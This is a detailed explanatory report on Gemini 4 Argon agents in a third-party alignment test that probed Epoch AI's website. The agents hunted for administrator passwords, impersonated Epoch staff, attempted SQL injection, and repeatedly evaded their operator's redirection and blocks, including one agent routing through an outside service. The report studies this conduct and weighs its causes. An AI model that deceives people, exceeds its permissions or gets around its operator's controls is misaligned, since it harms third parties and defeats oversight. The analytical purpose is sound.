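# Epoch AI's account of Gemini agents probing its website in October 2026

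## Who was involved, what was tested and when

In late October 2026, AI agents running on Google's new model Gemini 4 Argon probed the website of the research institute Epoch AI for administrator passwords. They also sent Epoch messages, posing in some as Epoch employees. The company Trajectory Labs, PBC was running the agents in a safety test and had not told them to break in or impersonate anyone. After Trajectory Labs moved the test to a replica of the site, agents reached the real one again. The main account from Epoch's side is its *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*, which counts three events in October and states that the agents accessed no private data.

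An agent, in this context, is a language model that takes actions by itself, such as requesting web pages or running code, to complete a task. Unlike a chatbot, which waits for a new message after each answer, an agent uses the result of each step to choose the next and can continue for hours without a person checking on it. Trajectory Labs was using its agents for an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves in ways its developers and users would accept, rather than how capable it is. Epoch uses that term in the full title of its report and calls the evaluation "third-party" because neither Epoch nor Google was running it.

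### The institute, the benchmark, the evaluator and the model

Epoch AI studies where AI is heading. It publishes data on models, chips, data centers and companies, and it builds benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems used to compare models. Epoch AI's *what is epoch* says the institute aims to help more people get a clear strategic picture of AI, and names FrontierMath as its best-known work at the time of writing. OpenAI commissioned FrontierMath to measure advanced mathematical ability. Epoch AI's *AI in math* describes it as a set of expert-level problems meant to test the limits of the best current systems. One reason it gives for choosing mathematics is that a program can check the answers. A typical problem of this sort therefore comes with an official answer, which has to be stored somewhere.

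FrontierMath is also private. Its owner withholds the problems and answers because they could otherwise end up in the text used to train new models, and a high score might then reflect memory more than skill. A person or agent looking for the answers should find nothing in textbooks or forums, so the obvious place left to look is Epoch, the institute that runs the benchmark. Its website, epoch.ai, has a section on benchmarks. Behind the public pages there might be evaluation logs, which record what a model was asked in a test run and how it replied, and these could well contain answers.

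According to *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Epoch AI's newsletter of July 31, the Open Problems part of FrontierMath consists of 50 unsolved research problems, of which AI had solved three by then. Anyone can browse them on the website. An open problem has no official answer until somebody solves it. The problems in Trajectory Labs' test also had no official answers, because Trajectory Labs had made them up.

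Trajectory Labs, PBC is an AI safety research company. PBC stands for public benefit corporation, an American type of company whose charter commits it to a public purpose alongside profit. Trajectory Labs chose the task, wrote the instructions and ran the agents, so only it could observe the test from the inside, while Epoch saw the traffic that reached its website.

Google released Gemini 4 Argon to developers, enterprises, scientists and consumers on October 13 (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*). At the start of the month, IBTimes UK's *Gemini 4 Argon Matches GPT-6 Astra on Key Benchmarks* (2026) described a rollout restricted to selected partners and cyber defenders (people who protect computer systems from attack) until Google had done more safety and performance testing. Google advertises the model for long tasks with many steps in cybersecurity and other fields, according to *Google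 Launches Gemini 4 Argon, a Frontier AI Model* (2026), which gives the launch price as $2 per million tokens (word fragments) that the model reads and $10 per million that it writes. At these prices, running dozens of agents at once does not require a large laboratory's budget.

Epoch has not independently verified that the agents ran on Argon, according to GeekWeek's *Niewinny asystent?*, a Polish article on the case. The identification comes from Trajectory Labs. There is no particular reason to doubt it, since a company generally knows which model it is paying for, but Epoch cannot confirm it from its own records.

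### The task and the instructions

The most detailed press account is 凤凰网's *谷歌Gemini 4 Argon安全测试失控* (roughly, "Google's Gemini 4 Argon safety test gets out of control", 2026), by the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, which draws on Trajectory Labs' own report. Trajectory Labs asked its agents to obtain the official answers to FrontierMath problems that do not exist. It wanted to see whether the model would break through security limits to finish the job. Punto Informatico's Italian article *Agenti Gemini 4 Argon possono aggirare le restrizioni*, which credits the security news site BleepingComputer, puts the number of invented problems at ten.

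The agents also had instructions to persist, which 凤凰网 translates as "never stop, never give up". GeekWeek reports that Trajectory Labs repeated the instruction many times and wrote "never" in capitals. Both accounts are translations, so the English wording may have differed slightly, but they agree on the substance.

Punto Informatico reports that the agents had permission to visit Epoch's website and look for the answers there. Reading public pages on epoch.ai, even a great many of them, was therefore part of the assignment. Hunting for an administrator's password, claiming to be an Epoch employee and SQL injection were outside it. SQL injection is an attempt to make a website's database run commands by typing them into an input meant for ordinary text, such as a search box. It works only if the site's programmers were careless enough to let the database mistake part of the typed text for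 a command. An attempted injection is therefore evidence about the agent, but does little by itself to show whether the attack worked.

During the first event, the agents worked on the live epoch.ai site. Afterwards, Trajectory Labs gave them a local copy of the site, but they could still reach the internet. It put them in a full sandbox, a computing environment closed off from outside systems, only in the last round.

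According to 凤凰网, Google's API safeguards were meant to be in place throughout the experiment. These are the protections Google applies when outside developers send requests to a model and receive its output through its API. Google published its approach on release day in a post, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), and in more detail in a technical document. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (Google, 2026) has separate headings for safeguards that act while the model is producing output and for monitoring and enforcement against accounts after launch. Neither 凤凰网 nor Punto Informatico specifies which of these were active in the test or whether any of them intervened.

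Leaving the safeguards on lets an evaluator test something close to the product that ordinary paying developers use, rather than an unprotected version that most people never use. It also exposes a gap in the safeguards, because a filter that screens for harmful requests has little to catch when a user asks for the answers to mathematics problems. Anything that goes wrong happens later, in steps the agent chose itself, and a safeguard has to recognize those steps one at a time. Trajectory Labs has since acknowledged that it relied too heavily on the model's built-in protections.

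### Why set a task that nobody can complete honestly

Asking for something that does not exist may look like a trick. The reasoning behind it is fairly simple, though.

Because the problems were invented, the agent could not find their answers by any permitted route. It could report that it had found no answers (and perhaps that the problems did not seem to exist), keep searching public pages, make up an answer, or try something it had no permission to do. This let Trajectory Labs test what the agent does once the permitted routes run out, which is when a model has a motive to exceed its permissions. If the problems had been real and their answers public, a competent agent would have found them, and Trajectory Labs would have learned only that it can search a website.

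The design also mostly keeps an agent's ability out of the measurement. When a problem has a solution, an agent that fails may be bad at mathematics, and one that gives the correct answer may have either solved the problem or stolen the solution. Here no correct answer is possible, so any answer that an agent presents as official is false, and an evaluator can tell this without knowing any mathematics. The evaluator does have to study the record of the agent's actions.

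People set impossible tasks by accident. They ask for a file that a colleague deleted or a figure that no one published, and they sometimes write the request in capitals. A model that responds by looking for passwords would be a problem in an ordinary office.

The order never to stop makes the design harsher, because an agent that correctly concludes there is nothing to find, says so and stops has literally disobeyed it. An agent could still have been honest and followed the order by reporting what it had found and then continuing to search by permitted means, however pointless. The wording therefore put pressure on the agents but didn't require any of the conduct that followed.

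Inventing the problems also gave FrontierMath some protection, since no agent could bring back a real answer to a fictitious question. It did not protect the website, because the agents looked for Epoch AI's real passwords and logs and used the names of its real employees.

### Eighty agents or forty

The press accounts appear to disagree on the number of agents. Punto Informatico writes that the researchers used 80. 凤凰网, citing Trajectory Labs' report, writes that about 40 began to probe Epoch's live site, and puts 40 in its headline.

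These figures are consistent if 80 is the total number of agents and about 40 is the number that went beyond ordinary browsing. The wording favors this reading, because "used" and "began to probe" describe different things. But neither article gives both numbers, and Punto Informatico moves directly from its 80 agents to the password hunting and the impersonation, as if all of them had taken part. Alternatively, 80 could be the total over several rounds of testing, with about 40 agents in the round that first reached the live site. In that case, nearly every agent in that round could have probed the site, whereas the first reading implies that about half of all the agents did. Until a source gives both numbers, it is safe to say that about 40 agents probed the live site, but not to calculate a percentage.

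### The order of events

Epoch dates all three events to October, and Punto Informatico places the test at the end of that month. 凤凰网 describes the sequence in some detail but gives no specific days. The table combines these accounts. Treating the second and third events as separate is an inference, explained below the table.

| Date (2026) | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Late October | First event: about 40 agents probe the live site. Epoch notices and opens an "agent hotline", a channel through which the agents can send messages to its staff. | 凤凰网; Punto Informatico |
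| The next morning | Trajectory Labs informs Epoch that the agents are its own. The two agree to continue on a local copy. | 凤凰网 |
| Late October, after the move to the local copy | Probable second event: agents reach the live site again, and do so once more after a block. | 凤凰网; Punto Informatico |
| Late October, after a broader block | Probable third event: one agent still obtains content from the live site. | 凤凰网; Punto Informatico |
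| By November 2 | Last round, in a sandbox: agents try to switch off a simulated control on network access. | 凤凰网; GeekWeek |
| November 2 | Trajectory Labs suspends all its safety tests. | GeekWeek |
| By November 18 | Epoch's own account of the events is public. | Epoch AI; GeekWeek |

Epoch's total of three matches the sequence reported in the press if it covers the original probing and two returns to the live site, one before Trajectory Labs barred all direct connections to the site and one after. But the agents had already got past a narrower block by the time of that ban, and Epoch may count that as a separate event. The total probably doesn't include the sandbox round, because those agents had no internet connection and Epoch couldn't have seen their activity.

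The table also contains fewer independent accounts than articles. 凤凰网 works from Trajectory Labs' report and Punto Informatico from BleepingComputer's article, and they tell much the same story in much the same order. Their agreement shows only that they passed on the story consistently. What Epoch recorded on its own website is the place to look for confirmation from a party that did not run the test.

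## What Epoch's records show of the first event

Epoch did not know about the test when the agents arrived, because Trajectory Labs had not asked its permission. It noticed abnormal activity on epoch.ai, opened a channel for talking to whatever was causing it, and found out the next morning whose agents they were. Epoch therefore recorded the first event as it would have recorded an attack by strangers. Its evidence is useful because nobody at Epoch had designed the test or had a theory about how the agents would behave.

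In the summary of its report, Epoch AI confirms that agents probed the site and impersonated staff, and names Trajectory Labs. The order of events and the counts of requests and messages come from 凤凰网, which attributes the number of agents to Trajectory Labs but does not say who made the other counts.

### How Epoch noticed, and what the agents wanted

凤凰网 reports that Epoch discovered the activity but does not explain how. A program looking for a way in tends to request addresses that no menu links to and gets many "page not found" and "access denied" replies, unlike ordinary readers, who follow links to a few pages and leave. With about 40 agents doing this at once, an administrator who checked the traffic log would probably have noticed quickly.

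The agents were trying to obtain administrator credentials (a username and password) and benchmark evaluation logs. An administrator's password might open the logs, but an administrator's account usually allows far more than reading one file. Its holder can often change what a site publishes, delete pages or look up other users. Trying to obtain such a password is more serious than searching too hard, because an agent that took one only to look up some mathematics would still have been able to do all of those things.

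Server logs record only the agents' requests. A request for a login page or a guess at the address of a log file hints at what an agent was after, but Trajectory Labs had better evidence in the agents' transcripts, which record what each agent wrote and did. 凤凰网 attributes its description of the targets to Trajectory Labs' report.

### Why open a hotline to an intruder

The usual response to unwanted traffic is to block it. Epoch set up the agent hotline instead.

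Asking the agents directly made sense given how little Epoch knew. A web request arrives with a network address and a short description of the software that sent it. The address often belongs to a rented server in a data center, and the sender can put anything in the description. Epoch could not have learned from either one who was running the agents or why. Language models generally respond to plain English, so asking them took little effort.

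凤凰网 reports that the hotline's messages helped researchers understand what the agents were trying to do, but it doesn't state the motive for the hotline. Blocking the agents would have lost that information. Because Epoch waited, the agents stayed active on a live site for several more hours, and Epoch took the risk that its defenses would fail.

The hotline also gave the agents an honest way to pursue their task. An agent could have written that it was an AI instructed to find the official answers to certain FrontierMath problems, and that it could not find them. Epoch's staff could have replied that the problems did not exist. This unplanned test of honesty was arguably better than the planned one, because an agent could now either ask real people or deceive them.

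The hotline could not reliably identify the operator. An agent knows only what its instructions or surroundings reveal about the people running it, so even a candid agent might not have been able to say who they were. Epoch learned the answer from Trajectory Labs the next morning. 凤凰网 does not explain what prompted Trajectory Labs to get in touch. Its staff may have read the transcripts overnight, or come across Epoch's invitation in them. Before that morning, Epoch could not rule out that the operator was a thief who wanted the benchmark's answers, or an AI company that wanted a better score.

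### What 36,411 requests amount to

In the three hours after the hotline opened, the agents sent 36,411 requests and 487 messages. These figures, the most striking in the press coverage, are easy to misread.

According to 凤凰网, the requests went to an interface that "the researchers" had set up beforehand. An interface here is a web address where programs send requests in a fixed format and get data back. The article doesn't name the address or make clear whether the researchers were from Epoch or Trajectory Labs. The interface was most likely the hotline itself, because the article gives the figures just after describing the hotline and counts the messages together with the requests. If so, "beforehand" would mean before the three hours began.

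If that is right, 36,411 is the traffic to one address that Epoch had created for the agents. It is not the number of attacks on epoch.ai, or even the number of pages the agents opened there. It leaves out whatever they did to attract Epoch's attention, and anything they did elsewhere on the site during the same three hours. Hardly any human visitors would use such an address, so there is little ordinary traffic to subtract from the count.

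The interface may instead have belonged to Trajectory Labs and handled the agents' outgoing requests. In that case, the figure comes from the evaluator and does not establish how many requests reached Epoch.

Over the three hours, the agents averaged about 3.4 requests a second, a modest rate that a typical website can handle without slowing down. Attacks designed to knock a site offline are many thousands of times heavier. If 40 agents took part, each sent about 910 requests, or one every 12 seconds, which is about as fast as an impatient person clicks. If all 80 of the agents that Punto Informatico mentions took part, each sent about 455 requests, or one every 24 seconds. These are averages, and a few agents could have produced most of the traffic.

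The agents sent one message for every 75 requests. The 40 agents averaged about 12 messages each, or one every quarter of an hour, so Epoch's staff received a new message every 22 seconds for three hours. One person could barely have read them at that speed, let alone checked who was supposed to be writing and sent a considered reply.

The other 74 of every 75 requests are unaccounted for. Some may have been failed attempts to send a message, or attempts to make the interface do things it was not built for. Many could have been agents checking for replies, as programs routinely do. An agent that did nothing but check every 12 seconds would make 900 requests in three hours, almost exactly the average. The total shows that the agents were persistent, but it is compatible with both a sustained attack and a lot of waiting. Judging how hostile they were would require sorting the requests by type.

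### Who the agents claimed to be

凤凰网 reports that in some messages the agents tried to pass themselves off as real Epoch employees, and in others they falsely claimed to be engineers and asked for information about the benchmark. The article quotes none of the messages and gives no number for either kind.

The article also mentions no honest messages. That is weak evidence that there were none, because there is little reason to include a polite inquiry in an article about agents running out of control. The two kinds of message it describes may account for nearly all of the 487 or for only a couple of dozen. The published description therefore fits both a model that lies in almost every message to a stranger and one that lies in a twentieth of them, which are different problems.

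The evidence that impersonation took place is much stronger than the evidence for how often it happened. Epoch AI reports it directly and needs no help from Trajectory Labs to do so, because its staff know who their colleagues are and can ask them whether they wrote a message.

Posing as Epoch staff was a poor tactic because the agents were writing to Epoch staff, on a line that Epoch had opened for AI agents. The tactic would be more likely to work at a company with thousands of employees and a busy help desk, where the person reading the message has never met the person named in it.

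The agents could have got the real names without reaching anything private. Research institutes usually list their staff, and researchers put their names on their publications, so an agent allowed to read Epoch's public pages would have found plenty of names.

凤凰网 does not specify whether the agents claimed to be engineers at Epoch, at an AI company or nowhere in particular. A vague claim carries less authority than a colleague's name, but it is harder to disprove because there may be no one to call. In both cases the agents told a real person something false to get information.

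### The attempted SQL injection

GeekWeek and 凤凰网 both report that the agents attempted SQL injection. 凤凰网 mentions the attempts right after the messages in its account of the first event, but does not say how many there were or which part of the site the agents targeted.

Epoch's account is the only source for the outcome. The title of Epoch AI's report refers to "attempted exploits". An exploit uses a flaw in software to make it do something its owner does not allow, and "attempted" implies that the agents found no flaw they could use. Epoch also states that no private data was accessed, so by its account the injections yielded none.

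It is less certain why the injections failed. The code of Epoch's web page shows that it was built with Astro, which by default prepares pages in advance instead of assembling them from a database for each visitor. An injected command has no database to reach on such a page. Other parts of the site may work differently, and the hotline had to store its messages somewhere. Careful programming would also have stopped the injections, even if the page used a database, so either or both explanations could be true.

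The failure says more about Epoch's website than about the agents' restraint, since they submitted the commands without knowing what would happen.

### The claim that no private data was accessed

Epoch's statement is short, has no qualifications, and covers all three events. It appears in the summary without a description of the checks behind it. It is easier to judge how reliable the statement is after separating three things that news reports tend to group together as "hacking".

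Probing means looking for a way in, for example by requesting many addresses to see which exist. An attempted intrusion is an action that would get past a security control if it worked, such as submitting a guessed password or an SQL injection. Successful access means the system releases something it should have withheld, or lets the intruder in.

Whether a request counts as probing or successful access depends partly on the site. Suppose an agent guesses the address of a page that no menu links to. The request is only probing if the page doesn't exist, but it is successful access if the page exists and contains private data that someone forgot to protect. An investigator therefore has to look at the server's replies as well as the agent's requests.

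Other recent cases show the difference. Describing other agents on government websites, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, distinguish aggressive probing from two crude hacking attempts that failed, one against a US Department of Education data site and one against Library and Archives Canada. An earlier cybersecurity test went further: Gemini got into the protected systems of three real companies, in one case by guessing passwords, as reported by Sinkewicz (2026), in *Google Gemini accessed protected systems of 3 real companies*. If Epoch is right, the first event involved probing and attempted intrusion but no successful access. (An agent did obtain credentials later on, but from the local copy.)

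Server logs can support much of that conclusion. For each request, a typical log records the time, the sender's network address, the page requested, a code showing whether the server fulfilled the request, and the size of the reply. If the server refused every request for an administrator's page, the agents did not get in by that route. If every reply to a suspicious request was the size of an ordinary error page, none of those replies contained a large part of a database. A log of 36,411 entries is small for web traffic. A program can sort it in seconds, and a person can then read through the unusual entries.

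But such a log rarely keeps the content of a reply or the text that a visitor typed into a form. A login with a stolen password looks much like a login by the password's owner. The log also covers only the web server, and an organization may keep its evaluation logs and benchmark answers elsewhere, with separate access records. To rule out access to private data, Epoch would need to check its login records, its databases and any other service the agents could have reached from the site.

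Private data could also have left Epoch through the hotline, without any technical break-in. If a staff member had believed a message from a supposed colleague and replied with something confidential, nothing in the server logs would look wrong. Epoch can find out whether this happened by reading its staff's replies, which should be manageable.

Trajectory Labs could fill most of the remaining gaps, because its transcripts should contain what the agents received as well as what they sent. Searching them for Epoch's passwords or evaluation logs would be a strong test of the claim. The test would be stronger if the two organizations also matched each request in the transcripts against Epoch's logs. 凤凰网 reports that Trajectory Labs told Epoch about the attacks, but does not mention any such comparison.

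Cable and colleagues write that they have "so far" found no access to non-public information "in these datasets". They had to qualify the finding because they were working from outside, with data from urlquery.net and the Portuguese web archive Arquivo.pt. Epoch owns the website and can see far more, so it can reasonably make a firmer statement. Even so, "we found no evidence of access" is easier to prove than "no private data was accessed", and one-line summaries tend to lose that distinction.

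The claim is probably true. Epoch noticed the agents while they were active and was in contact with them for hours. It also had a strong reason to investigate thoroughly, because leaked answers would undermine FrontierMath. But that also gave Epoch a reason to want to find that nothing leaked, so checking the claim against the transcripts would be useful.

The statement also covers only access. A successful SQL injection can let an attacker change or delete data as well as read it, and so can an administrator's password. No account of the first event reports that the agents altered anything on epoch.ai, and Epoch's description of the exploits as attempts suggests that they did not. To confirm this, Epoch would have to compare the site and its databases with a copy from before the agents arrived.

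## What the records show of the second and third events

Trajectory Labs continued testing after the first event. On the morning it told Epoch whose agents they were, the two organizations agreed that the agents would work on a local copy of epoch.ai instead of the live site. Agents reached the live site again anyway. The press accounts give no exact dates, request counts or detection times for these returns, so much of what happened has to be inferred from what each party could have seen.

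### The move to a local copy

The accounts of the agreement differ slightly. 凤凰网 describes a joint decision made after the two sides talked. Punto Informatico writes that Epoch, once informed, allowed the test to continue on a copy, which sounds more like Epoch agreeing to a request from Trajectory Labs. In both accounts, Epoch knew about the later testing and accepted it, which was not true of the first event. Neither article suggests that Epoch accepted more traffic on the live site, and there would have been no need for a copy if it had.

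Trajectory Labs ran a local copy of Epoch's site and set up its network to send agents there when they requested Epoch's address. An agent could then guess passwords or attempt an SQL injection without touching Epoch's systems. The setup relies on the redirection, and it works better if the agents don't notice that the site is a copy.

It is unclear what Trajectory Labs told the agents about the change. They originally had permission to look for answers on Epoch's website, and neither article reports a new instruction to stay off the live site. Without one, an agent that went back was getting around an unexplained redirection to reach a site it had permission to read. Disobeying a direct order would be worse. Punto Informatico's heading for this part of the story translates as "AI agents ignore instructions", but the text below it mentions only restrictions and quotes no order that the agents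 broke.

### The second event: agents return to the live site

The second of Epoch's three events most likely covers the agents' direct returns to the live site, and the third most likely covers an indirect return.

According to 凤凰网, some of the agents realized they were looking at a copy. They looked for the real site, got past the redirection and connected to the site. Trajectory Labs then blocked the route they had used, but the agents found another and could open the site's pages again.

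"Realized" implies that the agents knew they were on a copy before they looked for the real site. 凤凰网 and Punto Informatico both report this order for at least some of the agents. The order matters because agents often try a second route when a page fails to load, and an agent could reach the live site this way without knowing it had left a copy. The evidence for the order presumably comes from what the agents wrote as they worked. Only Trajectory Labs has that text, and neither article quotes it.

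GeekWeek lists "escaping from the test environment" among the things the agents did, which makes the second event sound more dramatic than it was. The agents still had an internet connection. To reach Epoch's website, they had to get past a redirection and later a block, each meant to keep them away from that one site, but they did not have to break out of a sealed environment.

#### What the agents did there

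The press accounts report only that the agents regained access to pages. They don't give the number of requests, and they describe the number of agents only as "some". The totals reported for the first event apply only to that event.

It is also uncertain whether the agents tried to break in again. 凤凰网 places the search for passwords, the false identities and the SQL injection before the move to the copy, and reports nothing similar on the live site afterwards. GeekWeek writes that the agents "repeatedly" tried to break into Epoch's servers, but about 40 agents were active in the first event, so this could be true even if there were no later attempts. Epoch AI summarizes the case as three events "in which agents probed our site and impersonated staff", which could mean that the agents did both in each event or that they did both at some point across the three. The second reading fits the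 press accounts better.

If the agents only opened public pages, as any visitor may, the second event was much milder than the first from Epoch's point of view. It was still an incident because the agents had got around measures designed to keep them off the site, after the two organizations had agreed on a way to leave it alone.

#### Who noticed, and how soon

Trajectory Labs must have noticed the first return before the testing ended, because it responded with a block. It must also have noticed the next one, because it then imposed a broader restriction. It is unclear whether the company was watching the agents live or reading their records between runs. The difference could be large, because at the first event's average pace of about one request every 12 seconds, a single agent unnoticed for a day could send about 7,200 requests.

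The first event, the move to the copy and every return to the live site all happened in late October, probably within a week or two. No return can have gone unnoticed for months, the way intrusions into company networks sometimes do.

Neither article credits Epoch with spotting the second event, although its staff had a good chance of noticing it. They had just dealt with the same agents and had good reason to watch the traffic. If the agents' requests still came from the same network addresses, Epoch could have searched its logs for them, and it may have done so.

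### The third event: public pages through an outside service

After the second direct return, Trajectory Labs set its network proxy, a computer that passes the agents' requests to the internet, to refuse all direct connections to Epoch's site. One agent still obtained the site's content through an outside service.

Punto Informatico specifies that this content was public, while 凤凰网 calls it only the content of the target website. Punto Informatico's version is more plausible, because an outside service without an Epoch password sees only what any visitor sees. It could have delivered private material only if Epoch had left it open to everyone. Epoch's statement that the agents accessed no private data also supports this version.

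The agent gained very little, because much of the same material was presumably on the copy and the answers it was looking for did not exist anywhere. The event also did Epoch almost no harm, perhaps adding a few page views. It matters because Trajectory Labs had by then tried a redirection, a block on one route and a ban on direct connections, and an agent had found a way past each.

How badly this reflects on the agent depends on whether it knew that its operator had blocked the site. If it saw only an unexplained error, it was behaving like an ordinary researcher when it tried another tool, since people often use outside services to read pages that are down or awkward to read. But if it knew about the block and went around it, it overrode a decision that was not its to make. The error message might settle the matter, since "access to this site is not allowed" would indicate a block more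 clearly than "connection failed", but neither article reproduces it.

The "one agent" in the third event is the number that succeeded, and more may have tried. The drop from about 40 agents in the first event to "some" in the second and one in the third could mean that most of the agents respected the new limits. It could equally mean that the limits made the live site harder to reach.

Epoch would have struggled to detect the third event on its own, because the request reached its server from the outside service, which may also send requests for many other people. Trajectory Labs could have detected it more easily, because its proxy and the agent's own record could both show that the request went through that service. If this was the third event in Epoch's count, Epoch most likely learned about it from Trajectory Labs.

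Google now knows about the agents' conduct, according to Punto Informatico, but it is unclear whether the company has strengthened the model's protections since.

### The credentials came from a deliberately vulnerable version

The most alarming detail in the press accounts is that an agent obtained credentials. 凤凰网 reports that it took them from a deliberately vulnerable version of Epoch's site and used them to open a page. Evaluators build such versions to see whether an agent will exploit a flaw it finds. Success there is evidence of how the agent behaves, but it doesn't show that the real epoch.ai has a flaw.

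凤凰网 doesn't say whether this version was the local copy or a variant of it, or in which round the agent found the credentials. It also doesn't say explicitly which page the credentials opened. The page was probably on the vulnerable version, since that is where credentials planted for a test would work.

The credentials probably gave no access to Epoch's live site. Copying a website from the outside captures its public pages but not its administrators' passwords, so Trajectory Labs would have had to make up the credentials for its weak version, and made-up ones would not work on the live site. If one had worked, the agent would probably have reached private pages, which Epoch says did not happen.

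This reasoning might not hold if the copy of the site included real credentials by accident. Epoch agreed to the use of a copy and may have helped to build it, and programmers sometimes leave a working password in a configuration file, which would be copied with a site's other files. Nothing in the press accounts suggests that this happened. Epoch could rule it out by checking whether the credentials match any it has ever used and by searching its login records for attempts to use them. The login records would also show whether an agent tried the planted credentials on the live site, which would be an attempted intrusion even though it failed.

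凤凰网 reports that some agents tried to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to tell people from programs, but does not say which site it was on. It would have been part of the test if it was on the copy, but if it was on the live site or a third company's site, the agents were trying to defeat a real control.

The agents also exchanged information with one another, including ways to get around restrictions.

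### What Epoch could see and what Trajectory Labs could see

Epoch has its own server logs, and Trajectory Labs has the agents' transcripts. The table shows what each could learn directly from its own records about the conduct described in the press. It is an inference from how such records normally work, not a list of what either party has published.

| Conduct | Epoch's records | Trajectory Labs' records |
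|---|---|---|
| Agents recognize the copy | Nothing | What the agents wrote |
| Agents return to the live site directly | The requests, and Epoch's replies | The requests, and the steps that led to them |
| One agent gets public pages through an outside service | A visit from that service, hard to tell from others | The agent's request and the text it received |
| An agent takes credentials from the vulnerable version | Nothing, unless the agent tried them on the live site | The whole episode |
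| Agents exchange information | Nothing | The messages, if Trajectory Labs kept them |

Epoch can confirm less about the second and third events than about the first, when it saw the agents' requests and received their messages. Only the agents' direct returns to its website would have left Epoch a clear trace of the later events, so it relies on Trajectory Labs' account for everything else.

Trajectory Labs has little reason to invent most of what it disclosed, because it is embarrassing for the company. Its agents went back to a site it had arranged to leave alone, and its measures to stop them failed more than once. The company could have an interest in making the model look dangerous, because alarming results attract attention to a firm that sells or publishes safety research. Any such exaggeration would more likely appear in the description of the agents' motives than in the list of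 connections, which Epoch could check against its own logs.

Matching the times of requests in the agents' transcripts and Epoch's server logs would also expose mistakes in interpreting either one. A researcher reading the transcripts of dozens of agents may overlook a connection to the live site, especially in a long run, but Epoch's server would still have logged it. Epoch may also have blamed Trajectory Labs for traffic that came from someone else, since other automated programs visit public websites every day.

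The accounts agree on the main points. Agents went back to the live site after the move to the copy, more than one restriction failed to keep them away, and neither Epoch nor the press reports that the agents obtained anything private. The accounts differ most on whether the later events included new attempts to break in or impersonate staff, as GeekWeek's and Epoch AI's summaries could be taken to mean. Epoch's logs and the hotline's messages could be used to settle this without the evaluator's help.

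Trajectory Labs kept testing with an internet connection after agents had returned to the live site. The press accounts do not mention whether it asked Epoch again before each new round, and neither set of logs would show this. Epoch had agreed to a copy on the understanding that it would keep the agents away from the live site. Once the copy had failed to do so, the agreement rested on an assumption that Trajectory Labs knew to be false. The two organizations' correspondence would show when Epoch learned of the failure.

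## What the test can show about Gemini 4 Argon

The test shows what the agents did much more clearly than why they did it. According to 凤凰网, Trajectory Labs stresses that its researchers never told the agents to break into a website or pose as employees. The agents therefore chose those methods themselves, but they had been ordered never to give up, and no permitted method could complete the task. The test may have revealed a fault that also affects Argon's ordinary work, or it may have produced behavior that would rarely occur there.

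The protections against misalignment didn't prevent this conduct, but the press accounts report no comparison run without them, so the protections may have stopped a great deal or nothing. Punto Informatico therefore goes too far in concluding that the test proves them ineffective.

### The case that the model is at fault

The instruction to persist was about how long the agents should work and did not change what they were allowed to do. Someone told "don't come back without milk" does not usually take that as permission to rob the shop if the shelf is empty.

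The impersonation is the hardest part to blame on the instructions. Looking for a login page is arguably an extreme form of looking hard, but the agent that posed as an Epoch employee wrote something false to another party, on a channel where a plain question would have been welcome.

The agents' misconduct also took several forms, namely password hunting, false identities, SQL injection and returns to the live site. An odd reading of the prompt might explain the password hunting alone or the false identities alone, but a general willingness to pursue the task without other people's permission explains all four.

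The best reply is that the agents understood the user well enough and were wrong to go along. Trajectory Labs asked them for FrontierMath's official answers, which are private and which Epoch would probably have refused to hand over even if the problems had been real. An agent might conclude that the user knowingly wants confidential material, and an order in capitals would strengthen that impression. Going along is still a fault, since a model should not help one party take another's private data. But the fault is excessive obedience, which a developer would correct by training the model to refuse or ask, rather than to listen more closely to the user.

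This reply is more convincing for the first event than for the later ones. In the later events, the agents got around their own operator's blocks, though they may not have known who had set them up.

Everything the agents reportedly did served their assigned task. This supports the claim that Argon can put finishing a task ahead of getting other people's permission, but not the claim that it has secret aims.

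### The case that the prompt produced the conduct

The agents could not complete the task by permitted means, and they had been ordered never to stop, so they could not quit without disobeying. Together, these conditions also gave a rare lapse many more chances to occur.

Suppose an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance at each step of trying something it has no permission to do, and that the steps are independent. Over 50 steps, the chance of at least one such attempt is 1 − 0.999^50, or about 5%. Over 1,000 steps, it is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. An order to keep going could therefore make an uncommon lapse common, even if the model is no more likely to commit it at any given step. Real steps are not independent, because an agent that has guessed one password will probably guess another, but more agents would still make a first attempt in longer runs.

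Prompt wording can also change a model's inclination to misbehave. A reader commenting on *testing gemini models for scheming tendencies*, which concerns earlier Gemini models, notes its finding that removing phrases such as "a powerful agentic AI" and "sandboxed environment" from the prompt reduced sabotage. The reader asks how much of the measured misconduct came from trigger phrases instead of misalignment. The same question applies to a prompt that repeats "never" in capitals.

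Evaluators accept that their test designs matter. In July 2026, agents in a cybersecurity test run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, acted against real people and organizations. AISI asks readers to interpret the incident with caution and points to its own evaluation design choices.

However, customers write such prompts too. Google also advertises Argon for tasks with many steps, so a run of 1,000 steps is normal use. If a tiny tendency at each step makes most long runs go wrong, the model has a serious defect for the work Google sells it to do.

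Similar conduct occurs in other settings. Transluce's *Incident Investigations*, which collects cases of agent activity on the public internet, includes a volunteer's October 14 post about agents running on MiniMax M3 and M2.7, GLM 5 and 5.2, and Grok 4.5. These agents tried to get around website restrictions during benchmark runs, though the post did not establish that any of them succeeded. The case suggests that this behavior is not peculiar to Argon and, since those agents presumably had other instructions, that it does not depend on Trajectory Labs' prompt. Neither inference is strong, because a list of cases doesn't show how many runs passed without trouble.

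The prompt probably had a large effect on how often the agents misbehaved. It explains much less about how they misbehaved, because nothing in the reported instructions suggested posing as someone's colleague.

### Whether the agents took the site for part of a test

Attacking a real site is worse if the agent knows the site is real than if it mistakes the site for a practice target. The agents' recorded reasoning, the text in which a model works through its next step before acting, is the obvious place to look for evidence of which happened. The press accounts quote none of it, so we can only infer the answer from what the agents did.

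Later, some agents recognized the copy and then went looking for the live site, so they cannot have mistaken the live site for the copy. They may still have thought they were allowed on the live site, since their original permission covered it.

The first event is harder to judge because some of what the agents met would have looked staged. The problems they were looking for did not exist, and partway through, a hotline appeared that let AI agents write to the staff. Hardly any real organization has one, so an agent could reasonably have suspected that the hotline was part of an exercise and that no person was reading the messages.

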